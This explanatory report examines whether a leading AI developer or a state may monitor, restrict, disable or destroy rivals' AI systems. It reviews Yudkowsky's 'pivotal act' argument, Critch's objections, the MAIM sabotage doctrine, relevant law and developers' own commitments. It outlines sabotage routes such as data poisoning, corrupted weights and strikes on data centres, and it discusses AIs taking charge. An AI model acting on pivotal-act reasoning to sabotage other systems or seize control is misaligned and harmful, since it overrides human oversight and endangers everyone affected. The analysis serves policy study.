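# Limits on unilateral enforcement by a dominant AI developer against other developers' systems

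## Who could enforce against whom, and which rules bind them

Unilateral enforcement means stopping or constraining another actor's artificial intelligence (AI) system on one's own decision, without that actor's consent or the authority of a court, a treaty body or the United Nations Security Council. The actor that might try this is a dominant developer, a company or state-backed project whose lead in AI would give it a good chance of succeeding against rivals' systems.

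*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Some people who study such systems fear that one careless or hostile builder could endanger everybody else, and conclude that whoever is ahead should hold the others back. Under one proposal, a single developer would use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action that prevents every other project from building dangerous AI. Under another, states would threaten to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, creating a stand-off that proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Whether either is lawful depends on who acts and how far the act goes.

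### What a lead makes possible

Developers train an AI model by running thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. The chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers call this processing power "compute", and they call the most capable models of the day "frontier" models. After training, the developer may keep the weights private and sell access over the internet (a closed model) or publish them for anyone to download (an open-weight model). An outsider who wants to hold a developer back can target the chips, the data, the weights or access to the model, and a lead in AI helps with some of these more than others.

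A lead in AI capability helps most obviously with breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. Anthropic's partners had access to the model before the public did and used it to find and fix bugs, so a small circle probably knew of weaknesses that others did not. However, the figure does not count successful break-ins, and organisations disclose flaws largely to repair them. A rival with a strong model of its own can also use it to fix flaws in its own systems.

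AI developers mostly buy or rent their chips, so the power to enforce by withholding them lies with chip makers, cloud companies and the states that regulate both. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose ways to make that power more precise. A chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if it had crossed a forbidden border. It could also require a new cryptographic permission at regular intervals and stop working without one.

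A state can withdraw access to finished models very quickly. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a case from June 2026. Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June, and on 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction some weeks later, but by then a French government advisory council had called the episode "the materialization of the kill switch". Such an order cuts off a developer's customers, but a rival that trains its own model on its own machines would keep that model.

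The most speculative advantage is a self-reinforcing lead. If AI systems can do AI research, the developer with the best system may improve faster than the rest and widen its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI research without human involvement "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. At that rate, a three-month head start would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The process might eventually produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

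Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The leader could gain what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and hold that position indefinitely.

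There are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a very advanced system might overwhelm competitors who had only today's AI but give no decisive advantage over those slightly behind. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons that take time to build. Nobody knows whether each improvement in AI research will make the next one easier or harder to find, and if harder, the lead will stop compounding. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, adds a practical doubt about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Building it first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the state would still need to turn it into wealth and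 power at a tolerable cost.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Published measurements show leads of months between countries and often of weeks between companies, but none shows that any company or state has dominance of this kind today.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Individual companies have held the lead for much shorter periods than the United States has. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay in first place of about seven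 weeks.

These figures may understate the American lead because they are based on public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the gap. It also cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about six and a half months of that lead through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

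The gap between American and Chinese models may now be growing. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the gap at up to nine months. It reported that the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model scored 47, though part of that score difference comes from a recent change in how the index works.

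An enforcer would also have to deal with more than one rival. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts a changing group of dozens of capable developers in China, compared with three leading ones in the United States. Many of the Chinese developers publish their weights. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, action against its developer might stop the next model but would not bring back the copies already released.

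No one knows how large a lead would suffice. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, put a related question to people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down. None of them could say clearly how far ahead would be enough. This matters for enforcement too, because a leader who cannot say when it is safe can always find a reason to act against the next rival.

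### The four measures

A dominant developer has four measures at its disposal, in rising order of intrusion.

*Monitoring* means gathering information about a rival's system without changing it. It can be very easy. Hendrycks and colleagues think an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or the office messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects.

*Restricting* means denying a rival something it needs from outside, such as chips, rented computing or access to a model, without interfering with the rival's own machines. The US Department of Commerce did this in 2026 when it tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the developer Zhipu AI then delayed its releases because it lacked advanced chips.

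*Disabling* means tampering with a rival's system so that it stops working or works badly. A saboteur might poison the training data, corrupt the weights or interfere with the software that handles faulty chips. Training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, so the victim may mistake the damage for bad luck.

*Destroying* means ruining the system or the facility that houses it. The clearest example is a missile strike on a data centre or its power plant. The computer worm Stuxnet physically damaged Iran's nuclear facilities without explosives, so the difference between disabling and destroying depends on the effect of the act, not the tool used. The line between restricting and disabling can also blur. If a chip is sold on the condition that it shuts itself down when it crosses a border, the shutdown enforces a restriction but also disables hardware in someone else's possession.

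### A running case

Company A, in State X, leads the world in AI. Company B, in State Y, is behind but is reportedly three months from a system that automates its own research. A and X believe that such a system would be dangerous if B controlled it. B has not attacked anyone, and neither B nor Y has agreed to outside interference.

A or X could read B's logs (the records its computers keep of the training run), corrupt the run, have suppliers cut B off, or strike the data centre in Y. A's own engineers might be able to read the logs or corrupt the run. To cut off B's supplies, A would need the suppliers' cooperation or an order from X. Realistically, only a state could strike the data centre.

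The report may be wrong, as intelligence about secret projects often is. And "three months" is a forecast of what B will be able to build, not of whether B or Y will attack anyone.

### Rules for companies and rules for states

International law chiefly binds states. Three of its principles protect Y.

The principle of sovereign equality, in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, gives all states the same legal standing, whatever their power. A state that leads in AI therefore has no more authority over another state than that state has over it. Under the rule of non-intervention, a state may not coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide (its *domaine réservé*). Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force between states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

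These protections belong to Y. B benefits from them because it operates on Y's territory, but if X breaches them by harming B, the legal wrong is to Y.

Companies answer mainly to domestic law, especially the law on computer crime and competition. A dominant developer is not a party to the UN Charter, and the Charter's ban on force in Article 2(4) is addressed to states. But the developer also cannot invoke the Charter's right of self-defence or the right to answer a state's breach with countermeasures, because both belong to states. It may have to satisfy the law of the country where its staff work and that of the country where the damage occurs, and these can treat the same act quite differently.

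| Act in the case | Company A, on its own | State X |
|---|---|---|
| Reading B's logs | Computer-crime law forbids the break-in | No general treaty bans spying; states disagree on whether a remote intrusion breaches Y's sovereignty |
| Having suppliers cut B off | Competition law limits pressure on suppliers and pacts with them | X may usually control its own exports, within its treaties and the rule of non-intervention |
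| Corrupting B's training run | Computer-crime law forbids the intrusion and the damage | Y's sovereignty and non-intervention stand in the way, and so does the ban on force if the effects are grave enough |
| Striking B's data centre | Ordinary criminal law covers violence and the destruction of property | The ban on force applies directly |

In practice, enforcement by companies and enforcement by states overlap. When Anthropic carried out its shutdown in June 2026, it was following its government's order. If state X instructs developer A to corrupt developer B's training run, the law of state responsibility treats the sabotage as X's own act, and state Y can hold X to the rules for states. X's order might protect A's engineers from prosecution at home, but it would not normally make their conduct lawful in Y. If A acts without instructions, X is not automatically responsible, but it still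 has obligations. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

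## The proposal that one developer stop all others

The best-known argument for letting one developer stop all the others comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls the decisive step a "pivotal act", though the term covers more than attacks on rivals. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend), defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry's examples include making people far more intelligent, running simulated copies of fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed so that they have time to solve alignment, and preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences. The last example, which means interfering with other people's projects, caused the dispute.

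### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Put as premises and a conclusion, the part about pivotal acts runs as follows:

1. A misaligned AI above a certain level of ability would kill everybody, so its builders must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters.
2. Several projects will reach that level. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
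3. These projects will not all hold back. Even if every large developer did, weaker ones would get there later, unless progress in hardware and software stopped across the whole world.
4. Building only a weak, safe system does not help, because a weak system cannot stop anyone else from building a strong one.
5. Therefore, while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to prevent the rest from building a fatal one.

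Yudkowsky argues that no mild action would be enough. If an action were weak enough to be harmless, he says, people could do it now, without AGI. Having a chatbot post well-informed arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but it would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

The argument became famous through the phrase "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI models). Yudkowsky offered this as an example and said in the same passage that he did not advocate it. He called it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level of what you'd have to do". He also thought it a poor plan in practice, because tiny machines searching for chips all over the world would have to handle an extremely complicated environment, which would make the AI controlling them needlessly hard to align.

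Yudkowsky's disclaimer covers only the example, however, not his general claim that the first developers with AGI must do something on nearly that scale. He writes that every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, and that he chose this example because he could honestly disown it.

Yudkowsky uses the pivotal act to show how hard alignment is, not to tell any existing company to attempt one. A developer would need an AI strong enough to stop everyone else and safe enough to be trusted with the job. He would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to meet even that standard. So if a company used its AI to stop another developer today, he would expect that AI to kill everybody. Since 2023 he has publicly asked governments to track and restrict AI chips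 instead.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected to this line of argument in April 2022, before Yudkowsky published his list. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first project with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down the others. By "forcibly" he meant hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending small robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with automated campaigns to get them closed down, or threatening them until they gave in.

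Critch's first objection concerned the plan's effects on the team pursuing it. The team would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop trusting it. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect one another of losing commitment to the plan. If the team obtained a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use that system quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch added a chief executive's worry that an employee willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might also walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the employer.

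Critch then considered how people outside the laboratory would react. Staff change jobs, so rivals would probably hear of the plan. They would fear that a laboratory planning to burn the world's GPUs might destroy the world by mistake, and they would hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. Critch also expected trouble with governments, because the plan means crossing state borders as well as breaking property law. Some participants in the discussion thought that the nearest government would arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as the team acted. In the running case, State Y would have strong reason to put soldiers around B's data centre once it learned what A intended, and State X might decide that A was too dangerous to leave in private hands.

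Critch's remaining objection is to the argument's logic. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build a fatal system. But he does not think it follows that the leading developer must stop them itself. Well before it has AGI, a developer could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critch even wants humanity to have devices that can destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse emitters, but he objects to AI developers planning to build and use them.

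This led Critch to separate the outcome from the way of reaching it. Suppose that the internet became much more secure and included a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed the network on everybody, and a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each built part of it, jurisdiction by jurisdiction. He admits that such a process needs a great deal of coordination and may well fail. He still thinks it safer, because it can happen piece by piece and does not raise alarm that one group is trying to change the whole world.

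### The replies

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would watch every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to acknowledge frankly that such things are scary.

Another commenter asked what a network based in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. If it fired, the United States would be attacking another country, however many institutions had helped to build the network. Critch can avoid this by having each state install emitters only on its own territory, but then a state that refuses stays outside the system. A pivotal process therefore solves the problem of consent only for the states that join, and somebody still has to decide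 whether to use force against the others.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, criticized Critch's hope that regulation would work. He pointed out that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though scientists have long known its dangers. Wentworth thought that AI would be much harder to ban, because its dangers are less obvious and its profits far larger. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the unilateral act in isolation and ignoring the harm that the intention does beforehand. Wentworth replied that Critch had to show that the problems of a unilateral plan are worse than those of getting all the major governments to act together, not merely that they exist. He believed that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others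 react, but he gave no calculation for this.

The comparison with virus research may make governments look more passive than they would be. States are slow to act on dangers to the public but may be quicker when a technology threatens their own hold on power. The American order against Anthropic's new models in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act. But that order applied to one company in the government's own jurisdiction, so it does not show that any government could halt AI development abroad, as Critch's alternative eventually requires.

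Wentworth's side also has a feasibility problem. If a team burned the world's GPUs, governments would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that melting the chips would count as a pivotal act only if it also stopped people from building new networked systems. The team would therefore have to prevent anyone from making new chips for years while defending itself against the world's armies. By then it would be running something close to a world government, and it is hard to see why that would be easier than persuading the existing governments.

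Some people agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but thought that a well-meaning team that happened to be able to commit one should do so. This position avoids some of the damage that Critch expected from years of planning. However, if every leading laboratory adopted it as a norm, each would know that the others might strike on reaching AGI, and much of the fear would return.

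### Where the disagreement lies

Critch and Yudkowsky both think that AGI could kill everyone and that several projects could reach it, and Critch quotes with approval the claim that no weak act would be enough. They disagree about whether anyone except the leading developer will stop the others in time. Yudkowsky assumes in his list that nobody will, but barely defends the assumption.

An example with invented numbers shows how waiting can be safer than acting. Suppose that developer A's system would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody if A used it to stop all other developers, and that each rival's system would have a 30 per cent chance. Suppose also that A could leave its system switched off while it waited. If B is the only rival and governments have an even chance of stopping B, waiting carries a 15 per cent risk (half of 30) and acting carries a 20 per cent risk, so A should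 wait.

Now suppose there are five rivals, as in Yudkowsky's forecast, and their failures are independent. If nobody stops them, the chance that at least one kills everybody is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Waiting would be the safer choice only if governments had a better than 76 per cent chance of stopping all five. Two people who put that chance at 90 per cent and 10 per cent will therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if they agree about everything else.

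The calculation is biased towards acting because it assumes that A's act would work and leaves out Critch's point that A's intention might push rivals into taking greater risks, which would raise the 30 per cent. Of the figures, A also has most reason to underestimate the one for its own system. People who doubt that a misaligned AI would kill everyone will reject the argument's first premise, but even those who accept it have to explain why A should be the one to estimate these numbers when B, Y and everybody else on Earth would bear the risk if A were wrong.

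One commenter on *pivotal acts means something specific* also objects to the term "pivotal act" itself, and thinks it nudges people towards heroic actions when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. Starting with the question of which single act would save the world leaves out most of what Critch proposed.

### Altman's three endgames

The idea had reached the head of a leading developer by October 2026. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* relates that on 19 October the technology publication The Information reported on an internal talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Infobae, he gave it in the week of 13 October. Altman described three ways in which the race for superintelligence might end:

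- An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspects the most powerful systems and monitors the use of computing power.
- The main laboratories merge or work under one organisation, like the physics laboratory CERN, and supply models to the participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- One developer builds an AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this the "Eliezer plan".

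Altman reportedly favoured the agency. He said of the last option, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. According to Infobae, the company planned to choose which path to support within a year.

All of this rests on The Information's unnamed sources. The other outlets repeat its report without independently confirming it. Altman's public remarks are consistent with the report. *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 he compared the oversight AI needs with the work of the IAEA. According to Infobae, he said on a podcast in July that it would be terrible for one company, person or model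 to hold more power than the rest of the world combined, even if this made the world safer for a while.

The name "Eliezer plan" is misleading because Yudkowsky imagined a developer using an aligned AI to prevent extinction, while Altman's version starts from economic power. Yudkowsky also said he did not advocate destroying the chips, and the "melting" in Altman's version may not be physical. In Inc. Russia's account, the dominant company stops rivals from getting computing power and, in the extreme case, switches off what they have. A company could restrict rivals' access by buying up the supply. One source told The Information that some employees heard the remark as a dig at Anthropic, though Yudkowsky does not work there.

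### What developers have promised

OpenAI's oldest promise on the subject, in its 2018 Charter, is to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This is nearly the opposite of a pivotal act, since the developer that is behind gives way to the one ahead. But the clause does not apply when OpenAI is in the lead or when the rival seems careless, and OpenAI decides which rivals count as careful. If A had made the same promise, it could say that B does not qualify. OpenAI also makes a broader commitment in the Charter that is more relevant to this problem, which is to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

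The company has repeated that aim several times in 2026. ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman’s current plans for ‘phase 3’ of OpenAI?* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a plan published in June that they did not want developers to hold concentrated power. They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In October, Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development* reproduced a post by The Information about "pacing 2.0", an internal OpenAI project to set limits on AI that continuously improves itself.

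On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay that makes the limits more explicit. In it, OpenAI rejects a race in which one company is the sole winner and proposes a ceiling on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The ceiling would rise over time, and developers could pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text, and other tests. For the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model does.

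These limits would restrain OpenAI as well as its rivals, unlike a plan to shut rivals down. OpenAI describes them as standards that all developers should share, but does not say who would enforce them or what should happen if one developer refuses. Such a refusal is when somebody might propose a pivotal act.

Anthropic's main safeguard is in the model itself. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour that the company tries to train into its models. Claude must never help anyone seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of military, economic or societal control. It must also refuse to help with lesser illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether the power is gained through a process widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or other checks can still restrain it, and whether its holders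 act openly. Secretly corrupting B's training run would do badly on all three. A separate rule forbids harmful offensive cyber operations that could cause substantial damage.

The constitution's absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent others from doing the same things. Claude may not help build a biological weapon, for example, but this does not permit it to break other rules to stop somebody else from building one. An AI that followed this principle could not justify a pivotal act by arguing that a rival's system would be worse.

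OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, addresses this less directly. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI says that humanity should control how AI is used, and rules out using its models to build cyber weapons or carry out mass surveillance. The models may not gather resources for their own ends or appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. These rules would bar a model from attacking a rival on its own initiative, and the ban on cyber weapons would cover many attacks that a person might order. They give less guidance than Anthropic's constitution on requests from OpenAI itself for less overt help in gaining control of an industry.

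A rule against the company seizing power does not settle how much power its AI should have. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the laboratories' real plan is to let their own AIs take charge for good reasons. Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI both reject that plan. Barak wants people to stay in control and use aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. He admits that this would require a cap on the speed of progress and that he does not know a good way to set one. His idea partly resembles the pivotal act, because the aligned AIs would have to hold the others back.

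Very few people could make a company keep any of these promises. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules and can change them. A model trained to refuse illegitimate orders might obstruct its developer for a while, but the developer could train another model without that rule. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainstream, generally available models, not those trained for specialised purposes.

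Inside the companies, the boards have the most direct power. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the foundation as a charity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic has the right to elect most of its directors. Both businesses are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over a failure to do so. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent. Shareholders could enforce only the duty to balance, not the Charter or the constitution. A consumer-protection agency might also act if a company's public promises were deceptive.

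The industry's joint arrangements are weaker still. Infobae reports that the accord developers signed at the White House in September has no binding enforcement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but Inc. Russia says they have not agreed on key questions. Meta and Nvidia oppose the body, arguing that it would protect the largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Neither B nor Y could normally sue A for breaking A's own constitution. If A attacked B's systems, B would have to turn to computer-crime law, which applies regardless of what A has promised.

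## Proposals for a state to sabotage or attack a rival's AI project

A company that broke into a competitor's computers could be prosecuted at home and abroad. States have intelligence services and armed forces, and courts cannot easily stop them from using these against a foreign data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do so if a rival came close to dominance. They think this stand-off, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They also think the fear of sabotage may keep states from seeking dominance.

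The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. MAD relies on retaliation, but under MAIM a state acts while its rival is still developing the system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

### How MAIM would work

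Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, set out the reasoning in four steps before they criticise it. For simplicity they assume that the United States leads and China follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, because it would improve its weapons and cyber defences so quickly that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist.
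2. China would rather risk a war than live under American domination.
3. The United States would rather slow down its AI development than fight China.
4. The two would therefore settle on restrained development, and avoid both a war and an all-out race.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival might lose control of its own system. The danger would be greatest during an intelligence recursion, because people would oversee little of the work. Even the developing state's allies would have reason to worry. A promise to use the system peacefully would not help much, and they note that Russia would not be reassured by one from the United States.

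Under MAIM, the state that is behind sabotages the one that is ahead. Because Company A has the lead, the doctrine gives State Y at least as much reason to sabotage A's project as it gives State X to sabotage Company B's. X could not adopt the doctrine against B and then object to Y applying it to A.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe five stages of escalation:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
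2. Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders quietly damage the project.
3. Open cyberattack: the attacker gives up secrecy and disrupts the data centre or the services it depends on.
4. Strikes on data centres: the attacker uses missiles or other weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would probably be unnecessary, but expect some leaders to consider it.
5. Wider hostilities: the attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

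The first stage, espionage, is a form of monitoring. The next two stages disable the system, and the fourth destroys it. The fifth goes beyond all four enforcement measures because the attacker is putting pressure on the rival state as a whole.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a state could shield a project from sabotage and attack. A data centre above ground cannot withstand modern missiles. Burying it would take years longer and cost far more, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have remarkably lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it needs for the race.

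Vulnerability alone might only make states nervous, so the proposal includes measures to keep sabotage from leading to war. States would tell one another which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond at each stage. They would build large data centres away from cities, so a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Later they would add verification, such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would last some years, until states could replace it with something more reliable. They also see it as a route to formal agreements, such as the treaty on superintelligence that some researchers have drafted, because wary states will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating.

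A simple model supports the prediction that states would sabotage one another, but not the hope that this would leave them better off. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins by treating the American-Chinese race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperating. In an invented example, each state scores 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur scores 4 and the victim 0. Sabotage then earns a state one more point whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both choose it and score 1 each instead of 3.

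Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in the single-round version of Root's game, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. In MAIM, by contrast, the fear of sabotage is supposed to make states hold back, so that sabotage is rarely needed. A single round cannot produce that result because neither state can punish or reward the other later. Over many rounds, restraint can be worthwhile, but only if each state can tell what the other has done.

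### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney see no AI equivalent of a nuclear launch, which is hard to miss or mistake for anything else. A state might conceal a data centre, and even a rival that knew about every data centre would struggle to judge how capable the models inside were or how much of a threat they posed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the transparency they propose would reduce it. MAIM does not create the uncertainty, but it makes a mistaken assessment more likely to end in an attack. A state that overestimates a rival's progress may waste money trying to catch up when it is not behind, but if it has a policy of sabotage, it may damage a harmless project and give the rival a reason to retaliate.

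The two sides also disagree about where to draw the red line at which a state would act. Wildeford and Delaney expect a rival to advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. In that case, they say, "disruption would clearly be warranted".

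This is a more precise threshold than "AGI", which they agree is too vague. However, a recursion means fully autonomous research, and a developer could approach full autonomy gradually. If B's AI did 95 per cent of the work and a few employees approved each experiment, B could say that it had not crossed the threshold. That might be true, and X would need very good access to B's laboratory to check.

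Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because everybody would notice if the grid failed, whereas the event that triggers MAIM takes place inside a rival's computers. A vague threat can deter an act that both sides would recognise, but it works less well when they may disagree about whether the act has happened.

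David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would give rivals more time to respond, but it would also cover more projects that would never have become dangerous.

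Slowing the race may not make it safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable because states would share a clearer picture of the risks. Miles Brundage thinks instead that speed leads companies and states to neglect safety and security, with worse consequences as the systems improve. By delaying superintelligence for years, MAIM could prolong the period Kreps considers most dangerous, but Brundage's argument implies that the delay is worth having if states use it to make their systems safer.

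### Whether an attack would work, and what would follow

Sabotage can set a project back without ending it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could rebuild a data centre, move the training run elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites so that an attacker has no single target. They suggest that a determined state might learn to train a frontier model secretly in this way, but they do not claim that anyone can do so already.

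A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, accepted that such changes would weaken it. The defender argued that today's largest projects need a great deal of computing power in a few places, and that states should try to keep it that way. A state might agree to concentrate its chips, or its rivals might threaten to attack any large data centre it tried to build underground.

That last suggestion makes the doctrine much broader, because a state would become a target for protecting its AI project even if it had not started a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that if a state hardens its project and refuses to negotiate despite repeated warnings, its rivals will have ample proof of hostile intentions. But states also have ordinary reasons to protect data centres. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the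 United States. Any government that saw those attacks might want to harden its own data centres, whatever it used them for.

The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that sabotaging an American project was too dangerous, and if the United States expected China to decide this, it would treat China's threat as a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy to show that vague threats can deter. If they are right, the policy should also deter states from carrying out the larger attacks that MAIM needs them to threaten.

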